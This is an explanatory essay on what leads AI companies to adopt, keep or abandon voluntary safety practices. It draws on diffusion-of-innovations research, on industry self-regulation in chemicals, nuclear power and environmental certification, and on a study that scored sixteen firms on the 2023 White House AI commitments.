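# What makes AI companies adopt or abandon voluntary safety practices

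## Voluntary safety practices and how companies take up new practices

A voluntary safety practice is one that a company adopts to reduce harm from its AI models when no law requires it. The practice still counts as voluntary if a law later makes it compulsory. Most such practices come from the few companies that train the largest general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

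Companies look for risks in two main ways before releasing a model. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers measure whether the model could give serious help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In red-teaming, staff or outsiders try to make the model misbehave so that the company can fix the faults they find. Testing by a body other than the developer, such as a government institute or a research group, is called a third-party evaluation.

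In a staged release, the company first lets a small group use the model, then widens access as it gathers evidence about the model's risks. Protecting model weights means preventing theft of the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the safeguards the developer has built around it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Companies usually build these policies around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A framework may include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. It may also include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones.

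### Promising, doing and dropping

Announcing any of these practices takes little effort and carrying them out can take a lot, so the two need separate names. Adoption is a company's decision to take up a practice. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a "normal" technology uses the word in much the same way and keeps "diffusion" for the wider social process by which adoption spreads. Implementation comes afterwards, when the company applies the practice in real decisions about training and release.

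A company can adopt a practice long before it becomes routine. Meyer and Goes (1988) wrote that innovations pass through an organisation in phases, from awareness and evaluation through adoption to utilisation and institutionalisation, and that few researchers had studied the phases after adoption. A company can also announce a practice without changing its daily conduct. This is symbolic adoption, which organisation researchers call decoupling. For example, a developer might publish a safety framework and then set its launch dates without consulting it.

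Abandonment means either dropping a practice or weakening it until it no longer constrains anything. Weakening is harder to spot. For example, a company can keep its framework on its website for years while raising a capability threshold each time a model comes near it.

The test for lasting adoption is stricter. The company must still use the practice, in a form no weaker than before, after at least one occasion when following it hurt the business, for example by delaying a launch or upsetting a large customer who wanted a safeguard switched off. If a company promised to hold back unsafe models but the promise never stopped it from releasing a model it badly wanted to release, it has not shown whether it would keep that promise.

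Outsiders can check what a company promised and published more easily than what it did. From outside, a launch that a safety team delayed by a month looks like any other, so some lasting adoption of safety practices probably leaves no public trace.

### Rogers's five attributes

Much of the research on how new practices spread began with studies of farmers. Everett Rogers, who interviewed Iowa farmers about weed spray for a doctorate in the 1950s, turned this research into a general theory. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) defines an innovation as any idea, practice or object that seems new to the people deciding whether to adopt it. The definition covers both municipal smoking bans and safety practices. According to Rogers, five attributes explain most of why some innovations spread faster than others.

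Relative advantage is how much better off the adopter expects to be with the practice than without it, in prestige and convenience as well as money. Red-teaming offers a strong relative advantage because finding an embarrassing fault before a launch helps a company avoid bad press afterwards. Researchers have long disagreed about how far money alone explains adoption. Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983) recounts how the economist Zvi Griliches explained about 30 per cent of the variation in the uptake of hybrid corn by its profitability, and expected sociological influences to cancel out in the long run. Researchers in Kansas then found that compatibility mattered more than profit in the uptake of hybrid sorghum. Another economist re-analysed the corn data and concluded that the two complement each other.

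Compatibility is how well a practice fits the adopter's existing aims, values and ways of working. Rogers gives the example of a health worker who spent two years urging the two hundred families in a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven. Local custom reserved boiled water for the sick, and explanations about germs did not convince most families to abandon it. Among AI practices, protecting model weights is highly compatible, since a company already wants to keep its most valuable asset from rivals. A pause commitment is close to incompatible, because an organisation built to train and release models would have to stop doing so.

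A practice is complex if people find it hard to understand and carry out. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons is complex because the company needs specialists, has to decide what counts as "serious help", and has to compare the model's help with what a person could find without it.

Trialability is the chance to try a practice on a small scale, and reverse it, before committing. Every Iowa farmer in a classic study of hybrid corn planted a small amount before planting more. Staged release allows this kind of trial almost by definition, because a company can open a model to a few hundred users and then close it again. A company can't try out a pause commitment in the same way, because it learns what it must give up only when the commitment requires it to pause.

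Observability is how easily others can see whether an adopter carries out a practice and what the practice achieves. Solar water heaters in California cluster on particular city blocks because neighbours see them and ask about them. Innovations that consist only of ideas or rules are harder to see, and Rogers expects them to spread more slowly. Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it changed a decision, which makes it easy to adopt one only symbolically.

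Adopters also change what they adopt, which Rogers calls re-invention. The 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* cites a national survey of American public schools in which schools were less likely to drop an innovation they had modified. AI companies have room to modify safety frameworks because each company writes its own thresholds. A framework that staff have fitted to their own release process may well be more likely to last. But companies can also use that freedom to loosen the framework, and a survey that records only whether a practice continued will not show whether it was weakened.

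### What the studies support

The evidence is stronger for some of the five attributes than for others. *Innovation characteristics and innovation adoption-implementation* (Tornatzky and Klein, 1982) reviewed 75 articles and found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity had the most consistent significant relationship to adoption, while trialability and observability were not among the top three. Later evidence for complexity is somewhat weaker. *Diffusion of Innovations and the Theory of Planned Behavior in Information Systems Research* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that every correlation generalised across studies except the one for complexity.

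These results may not apply to AI companies. Many of the people in the early studies were American commercial farmers, and studies of organisations have often contradicted one another. The results also concern the decision to adopt a practice, but a safety practice matters only if the company keeps it up. Observability may have little effect on whether a company adopts a practice but a large effect on whether it keeps its commitment, since nobody can protest at the lapse of something they could never see. Trialability might make both adoption and abandonment more likely, because a company can usually drop a practice easily if it can try it easily.

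All five attributes are perceptions. Moore and Benbasat (1991), in *Development of an Instrument to Measure the Perceptions of Adopting an Information Technology Innovation*, built a questionnaire on that basis, measuring how people see the act of adopting a technology rather than the technology's own properties. The difference matters because two adopters can see the same property differently. A two-week test is a nuisance to a developer with no close rival but a threat to one that expects a competing launch the same month, and each will decide based on how it sees the delay. Rogers likewise says that "objective" advantage matters less than whether the adopter sees one. Executives of AI companies disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so the perceived advantage of the same safeguard varies from firm to firm.

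Good evidence that a practice works does not ensure its quick adoption. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. Those sailors stayed healthy, but 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. It readily adopted new ships and guns in the meantime, but rival scurvy remedies had their own champions, and James Lind, the physician whose 1747 experiment confirmed the value of citrus, was not prominent in naval medicine.

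### Preventing something that may never happen

Lemon juice was a preventive innovation, one that people adopt now to lower the chance of a later harm that may never come. Seat belts, inoculation, insurance and most AI safety practices are also preventive innovations. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that they spread slowly, partly because the reward for adopting them arrives late. The 1983 edition of his book *Diffusion of Innovations* also notes that the benefit comes at an unknown time, which makes it hard to demonstrate. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, call the result of successful prevention a "non-event", and a company whose safeguards deterred an attacker therefore has no event to show as evidence that they worked.

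When serious accidents are rare, a company can learn almost nothing about whether a safety practice works from twenty model releases without one. Suppose each release carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, and the practice halves it. After twenty releases, a company that used the practice has about a 90 per cent chance of having had no serious accidents, compared with about 82 per cent for a company that did not.

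The same Finnish researchers, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, also found evidence on the other side. In their survey of 284 people, solar power's preventive quality, its contribution to avoiding climate change, did more than any other factor to increase the stated intention to adopt it, although the researchers had expected it to put customers off. But the respondents had volunteered through an electricity company's website, they reported intentions rather than purchases, and the solar contract on offer had a basic fee of about €4 a month. People may like prevention when it costs them very little, but it can be expensive for an AI company with a launch date.

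### An invented example

A hypothetical company is about to release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident. The accident would cost the company $2 billion and other people $20 billion. A safety practice would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent but delay the launch by two weeks, costing the company $30 million a week.

The practice lowers the risk by half a percentage point. This saves the company an expected 0.005 × $2 billion, or $10 million, but the delay costs it $60 million. Everyone else saves an expected 0.005 × $20 billion, or $100 million. Society as a whole therefore avoids $110 million in expected harm. After subtracting the cost of the delay, it gains at least $50 million, and more once we count the revenue that goes to the company's rivals during those two weeks. Managers who consider only the company's money will skip the practice, even if they judge the risk accurately.

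Several changes would alter the sum:

| Change | Company gains | Company pays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | $60m | −$50m |
| Company liable for half of other people's losses | $60m | $60m | 0 |
| Company liable for all of them | $110m | $60m | +$50m |
| Customers who value the practice bring $50m in extra profit | $60m | $60m | 0 |
| Same customers, but the company only announces the practice | $50m | 0 | +$50m |
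| Rivals delay too | $10m | $8m | +$2m |

Liability leads the company to adopt the practice once it has to pay for more than half of the harm to others. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes this general pattern in industries from steamboats to meatpacking, where companies compete by cutting safety while others bear the cost, and stop when regulation makes them bear it themselves. But if a loss of $8 billion would bankrupt the company, an accident cannot cost it more than that, however large the court's award. Halving the risk is then worth at most $40 million to the company, so it still skips the practice.

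Customer demand reverses the choice if it adds more than $50 million in profit and customers can tell whether a company has carried out a safeguard or only announced it. Buyers often cannot tell, because they have trouble judging a product's safety. When they cannot, a company that only announces the practice and launches on time ends up $50 million better off than one that carries it out, so demand for safety rewards symbolic adoption.

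The figure for rivals needs a further assumption, that $26 million of the $30 million weekly loss is business that goes to competitors who launch in the meantime and the other $4 million is the cost of income arriving late. If every company waits, only the $4 million a week remains, and the practice pays for itself. This holds as long as competition accounts for more than $25 million of the weekly loss. But the choice reverses only for companies acting together. With two equal rivals, one that launches while the other waits takes $52 million of the other's business, far more than the $2 million it would earn if both waited. A competitor clause protects a company from being the one left waiting, but it doesn't stop a rival from launching first. Preventing that takes a binding rule, or an agreement that lets each company check on the others and punish a breach.

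The calculation can also change without any action by courts, customers or rivals. If managers believed the chance of an accident was 6 per cent, they would value halving it at $60 million and would break even. If engineers could finish the work in a little over two days, the delay would cost only about $10 million, which the company's own gain already covers.

### Two ways of giving a practice up

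A company can drop a practice it has adopted, and adopters of innovations often do. Rogers calls this discontinuance. The 1983 edition cites a study of Wisconsin farmers in which, in any given year, about as many people dropped an innovation as took it up for the first time. Some adopters drop an innovation for a better one (replacement), as slide rule owners did when pocket calculators arrived. An AI company would be doing this if it retired manual red-teaming because automated attacks found more faults. Others drop an innovation because they are dissatisfied with how it performs, which Rogers calls disenchantment. For example, a company might give up red-teaming because three rounds delayed three launches and found little.

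Outsiders can easily confuse abandoning a safeguard with improving it, because a company that gives one up has a strong incentive to present the change as an improvement. A fair check is whether the new arrangement would stop a release that the old one would have stopped.

A company may also drop a safeguard because its rivals manage without it, even though it still thinks the safeguard works. Rogers's idea of disenchantment can stretch to cover this, since it includes innovations that no longer seem to offer an advantage over the alternative. The remedy is different, though, because better tests might restore engineers' faith in testing but would do little for a company that is losing customers to a faster competitor.

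Why a company adopts a practice affects how long the practice lasts. Rogers concluded from family-planning programmes that payments raised the number of adopters, but that people who adopted partly for the payment had less motive to continue. For an AI company, the incentive might be a favourable headline or goodwill in government, and it can get either on the day it announces the practice. Late adopters also drop innovations more often than early ones, partly because they have fewer resources to make the innovations work. A small developer that copied a larger competitor's safety framework but hired nobody to run the tests would be likely to drop it.

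## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and environmental management

Other industries wrote safety rules for themselves long before AI companies did. American nuclear utilities began in 1979 and chemical manufacturers in the 1980s, and thousands of factories signed up to an international environmental standard after 1996. Researchers have since checked what some of these companies did after joining, in one case using ten years of pollution records, and found that the programmes differ a great deal.

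### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the rest of the chemical industry shared the blame. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's own polls showed that most people, unless they lived near a plant, did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. Nash notes that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

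The industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of it. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, from emergency planning with neighbours to the safety of customers who bought the chemicals. The codes covered how a company organised itself but set no limits on its pollution. A member had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose its own target. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

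Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled a company for this by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law, which limits how far competitors may punish each other, was part of the reason for this leniency.

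### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox could test the programme because Congress, after Bhopal, had required American factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The records start in 1987. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from that year to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

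King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill the government treats as an emergency, because a total in pounds would have counted food colouring the same as phosgene, a chemical weapon. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit that year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They counted a company as improving if its average score fell.

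Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members. In the main comparison they improved more slowly, though the gap was small compared with the usual variation between companies. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record in other years. This test can detect the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement, but much weaker reason to think that it slowed them down.

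The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those ten years, but improvement sped up more among companies outside Responsible Care than among its members. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' and neighbours' attention to the companies that had stayed out.

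King and Lenox also found that members tended to be large and well known (measured by asking business students which names they recognised), and to pollute more than other companies of their size in the same branch. These companies had the most to gain from looking respectable. Before the programme, each company's own response to public pressure gave outsiders some idea of how seriously it took pollution. Afterwards, every member could point to the same codes, and after an accident it could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" that attracts companies with something to hide and then removes some of their reason to improve. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of free riding, since a company that does nothing still benefits when the industry's reputation recovers.

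The codes covered more than emissions, and members may have seemed to pollute more in 1990 because they reported more honestly. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and their result on pollution was harsher. Plants owned by members emitted about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by others. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same researchers found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. If both results are right, the code seems to have worked where following it was already in the company's interest. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from steady pollution falls on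 people downwind.

### Adding outside checks

By the late 1990s some industry leaders were saying publicly that the results had disappointed them. In 2002 the association replaced the codes with a single management system. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry responded to a follow-up of the King and Lenox research by saying that the criticised codes no longer existed and that members now had to follow a security programme "with third-party verification". Outside certification of the management system followed.

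King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report had credited the research with a direct role in reforming the programme. This is evidence that embarrassing data can change a voluntary programme, but not that certification reduced pollution. The two studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger can't show whether it did, because their data end before certification began.

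### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry had outside checks almost from the start. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves and which no law created. INPO periodically evaluates each plant on site, accredits training, analyses accidents and near misses, and sends help to plants that need it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also describes an advisory council of 9 to 15 people from outside INPO's membership.

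The first inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look. The results went to people who could act on them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at a yearly conference where the institute shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst. The public doesn't see the ranking, but having it seen by a few dozen peers whose opinions they cared about seems to have been enough to motivate the executives.

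Those executives also had money at stake in each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, every reactor operator has to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that reactor's insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective than...*, a blog post very critical of the federal regulator, Devanney argues that Three Mile Island made the utilities realise that they were in effect insuring each other. He adds that membership is voluntary only in theory, because it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside the institute. The threat of losing insurance is a sanction that the chemical association never had, and the institute doesn't have to impose it.

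The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also oversaw the plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase borrowed from Joseph Rees, the political scientist who studied the institute most closely.

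Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main account of the institute, treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the belief among nuclear executives that a bad accident at one plant could finish the whole industry. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, where King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. Every nuclear utility joined the institute, and the government tightened its own rules after the accident that led to the institute's creation, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, Place, who works at the institute, calls the industry's progress over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

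The institute was still active 47 years after the accident that led to its creation, when it helped the NRC write the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

### Certificates and inspectors

Nuclear plants had peer inspectors, insurers and a regulator all at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. The effect of outside audits is easier to isolate with ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To earn a certificate, a plant must review its environmental practices, draw up a plan, make named people responsible and set up a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. A plant doesn't have to show that it obeys the law more often than before. But it does have to be audited by an outside firm every year. The first audit cost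 from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and an EPA official put the full cost of certification for a large plant at about $1 million.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared 3,709 American plants, of which 151 were certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, by the end of 2001. They concluded that certification reduced the share of time plants spent violating clean air rules in 2000 and 2001 by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

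Most of that effect comes from a statistical adjustment. Certified plants were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and uncertified plants 12.5 per cent, a gap of about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash reached 25 days by estimating that the certified plants would have been in violation about 19 per cent of the time without certification. Plants that were always or never in compliance were the least likely to join, and those that joined also seemed more prone to violations for reasons the data did not record.

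The adjustment is reasonable, but its main assumption is that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. A dirty plant might also be harder to keep within the rules. Potoski and Prakash report that the result survives without this assumption, although the model then relies on its other statistical assumptions, and that certified plants also do better in simpler models. Timing is also a problem, because the study counts a plant certified late in 2001 as certified for two years in which it mostly wasn't. The study seems to be moderate evidence that certification helped, but how much it helped is quite uncertain. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified plants also pollute less on average.

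This standard and Responsible Care both ask mainly for paperwork, but the standard's management system and audits may explain why it does better. Potoski and Prakash think that the management system helps plants that break rules out of ignorance, and that the auditors deter those that would break them on purpose. Managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly mentioned the external audit as a safeguard against shirking.

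A certificate alone doesn't guarantee much. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that were all certified to an international standard. The companies chose how fully to comply based on whether customers cared, whether they checked, and how they were likely to respond to a failure. Some had therefore passed an audit while adopting the standard only symbolically.

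Government inspectors seem to have a similar influence to demanding customers. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of the plants had reported their own violations to the EPA, under a policy that reduces penalties for self-reported violations, and had promised to police themselves from then on. Plants were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

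These two findings can both be true because a threat at the moment of signing gives a company a reason to sign, but that reason disappears once it has signed. The possibility of an inspection in any year gives it a reason to keep complying. The payments in Rogers's family-planning programmes had a similar weakness to the threat at signing.

Short and Toffel also found that plants with bad records were significantly less likely to keep their word. This is a problem for any programme that, like Responsible Care, attracts the worst performers. Potoski and Prakash's estimated effect was slightly smaller when they looked only at plants with spotless records (6.5 points against 7.7), which seems to suggest the opposite, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty around the two estimates. It is also possible that bad performers improve when audited but not when they have to police themselves.

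### Copying a practice and then dropping it

All these studies concern companies that stayed in a programme, whether or not they met its requirements. There is less research on why organisations leave, and much of it starts from how they came to join.

In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) found that most research on how management techniques spread assumed that organisations choose freely and know what they want, so a technique spreads because it works. He described three other possibilities. A powerful outside body, such as a government, may push organisations into adopting a technique. Organisations may follow people whose business is promoting new techniques, such as consultants and business schools, which he calls fashion. Or they may copy each other, which he calls a fad. In each case a useless technique can spread and a useful one can disappear. In *Management Fashion*,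 Abrahamson (1996) describes the beliefs behind such techniques as "transitory", and other researchers have described a typical cycle in which enthusiasm fades once managers notice that the results fall short of what the promoters promised. The 1991 article argues that these things can happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

Rao, Greve and Davis (2001), in *Fool's Gold*, measured imitation and later abandonment among stock analysts choosing which Nasdaq-listed companies to cover between 1987 and 1994. Analysts tended to start covering a company when other analysts had recently done so. Those who followed others in this way were more likely to overestimate the company's profits and to stop covering it later.

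A simple example shows why copying can end this way. Suppose a new practice is equally likely to be worth having or not, and a company that tries it gets the right answer two times in three. The first two companies each try it, like the result and adopt it. The third company's trial goes badly, but it sees that the other two were satisfied, decides its own result was probably a fluke and adopts the practice too. Every later company reasons the same way. A hundred companies may adopt the practice because of two trials, and there is a one in five chance that both were wrong.

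The third company's commitment is also fragile. It has two good results, both second-hand, and one bad result of its own. One more bad result would make the odds even, and another would turn them against the practice. A company with six successful trials of its own would tolerate far more bad results. Imitators therefore tend to drop a practice early, and if they see a respected competitor drop it first, they lose much of their evidence for it.

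Disappointment with safety practices probably takes a different form. An analyst learns within months whether a company's profits matched the forecast, but a developer that copied a rival's dangerous-capability evaluations gets no such feedback. It still pays for the evaluations at every launch, and could drop them without any evidence that they had failed.

### How far this applies to AI

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so the industry looks more like nuclear power than like chemicals, where the King and Lenox sample had 1,500 companies. The heads of the AI companies could all meet in one room, and a ranking shown to them in private might well embarrass those near the bottom. Each company also has some reason to care about the others' safety, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them.

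But nuclear utilities had less to lose by helping each other, because regulation limited competition between them. A utility could tell another how to run its reactor more safely without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same users and researchers, and an honest account of a model's weaknesses is useful to a rival. They also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, as reactor operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. Their reasons to care about competitors' safety are therefore mostly reputation and fear of regulation, the same motives that produced Responsible Care.

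AI products also change faster than reactors. A reactor runs for decades and changes little between inspections, while an AI company may release several models between annual audits. Certifying only the company's procedures is risky, because both Responsible Care and the Chinese certificates show how easily a company can have the right procedures on paper without changing what it does. Proposals for independent AI auditors have to address this problem, perhaps by having the auditors test some of the models.

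Measurement is the hardest part of this research to apply to AI. King and Lenox found that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster. They could show this only because the law required every sizeable plant, member or not, to report its emissions in pounds, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no agreed unit of harm and no such record. Potoski and Prakash instead used violations of clean air law, but that method works only where a relevant law already exists. The obvious alternative is to count accidents, but King and Lenox thought these were too rare to reveal much about a chemical company, and the later researchers who did use them had data from thousands of plants.

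## The 2023 White House commitments: sixteen companies scored

AI has no pollution register, but sixteen companies did make the same promises to the American government, and researchers have scored them on what they published afterwards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The scores come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

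### Eight promises

The last column shows how many yes-or-no questions the researchers later drew from each commitment.

| Commitment | What each company promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts test models for misuse, social harms and national security risks | 3 |
| Information sharing | Share information about dangers with other companies and with governments | 4 |
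| Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and dishonest staff | 3 |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses | 2 |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| Public reporting | Publish what major new models can and can't do, and the results of safety tests | 7 |
| Research on social risks | Support work on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 4 |
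| Society's greatest challenges | Help apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The commitments run to about three pages and contain no deadlines or penalties. The White House set up no way to monitor what companies did. Companies could decide for themselves how much red-teaming was enough and what it meant to "commit generally" to protecting children. They intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

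The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), also had a narrow scope. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, quoted in Help Net Security's *US companies commit to safe, transparent AI development*, objected that this exempted the products companies were already selling. A company trailing the leaders could also release new models for years without these commitments covering any of them.

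The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed that gap by covering any model stronger than the company's own best. But it loosened the red-teaming commitment. Companies had to give significant attention to the listed risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues first split each commitment into separate actions, using the White House's wording. The commitment on weight security became three questions: whether the company keeps weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. The eight commitments produced 30 questions, or 480 scores for sixteen companies.

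Each question had written criteria for earning the point. A company had to describe controls specific to model weights, for example, so general good practice in cloud security didn't count.

They then collected what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, including technical reports, policies and blog posts. To catch documents they had missed, they used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything each company had done on each question since the start of 2023, and checked the pages it found. They ignored leaks and news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta.

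Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question, giving one point if the published evidence was sufficient and none if it wasn't. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording.

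A company's overall score is the share of the 30 available points that it earned. Public reporting has seven questions and third-party reporting has two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much.

### How OpenAI earned 25 points

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3 per cent). It earned all three points for red-teaming because its report on o1 described tests by its own staff and by outsiders that covered every risk on the White House list. It earned all four points for information sharing, partly because it gave new models to the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, before releasing them. It also earned full marks for third-party reporting (two points) and watermarking (four points).

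OpenAI lost one point on weight security. It had described secure research environments and a system that controls access to the weights, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider threat programme. It lost two points on public reporting because it listed prohibited uses but not appropriate ones, and described o1's safety problems without giving a full account of the model's limitations.

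The last two points show how much a score can depend on wording. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the commitment mentions "trust and safety teams", and the researchers found no reference to one. OpenAI and Microsoft also launched a $2 million fund for public education about AI. This didn't count because the companies described it as improving understanding of AI's capabilities, while the commitment also covers the technology's nature, limitations and impact. None of the sixteen companies earned that point.

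Apple came last with four points, or 13 per cent. It had joined a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, described what its models could do, and published research on safety and on privacy. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before.

### The results

The average score in the published paper was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). No other company scored above 53.

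Watermarking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92 per cent. Information sharing averaged 53 per cent across its four questions, and third-party reporting averaged 34 per cent. Wang and colleagues gave weight security the lowest average, 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Together, the other four commitments averaged about 52 per cent.

A revised version of the paper gives an average score of 53 per cent overall and 23 per cent for weight security. The rise in weight security comes entirely from Palantir, which originally scored zero but got full marks by default after the researchers decided that it doesn't develop frontier models. That decision raised the weight security average by more than a third, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

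Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the second round. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. Signing early probably mattered less than being a large developer. Six of the seven first-round companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced models, and they averaged 74 per cent. Inflection, the seventh, scored 37 per cent. Forum membership itself counted as evidence of information sharing, but this added at most two points out of 30, or about 7 of the 34 percentage points separating members from everyone else.

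### Why some promises scored better than others

The clearest evidence about how a practice's burden affects adoption comes from the information-sharing commitment. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, since they all belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did by giving the institute access to their models. Joining a consortium takes little effort and is good publicity, whereas giving officials an unreleased model lets them find its faults.

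Public reporting followed a similar pattern, with companies disclosing most readily where disclosure itself had what Rogers calls a relative advantage. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell them, and all but Apple listed prohibited uses. But Amazon and Google described adversarial testing without giving the results, even though both published detailed reports on their models.

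Watermarking scores were high partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and automatically received full marks. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, even with Apple at zero. An existing industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file helped them, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind it. A shared standard makes a practice less complex, and also more observable because outsiders can check a file for the record.

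The effect of precise wording is harder to judge, because vagueness seems to have made the scores less reliable in both directions. Vague commitments scored badly when the researchers read them strictly. Only Google and Inflection, for example, earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams. But vague commitments could also be easy to meet. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, because the researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

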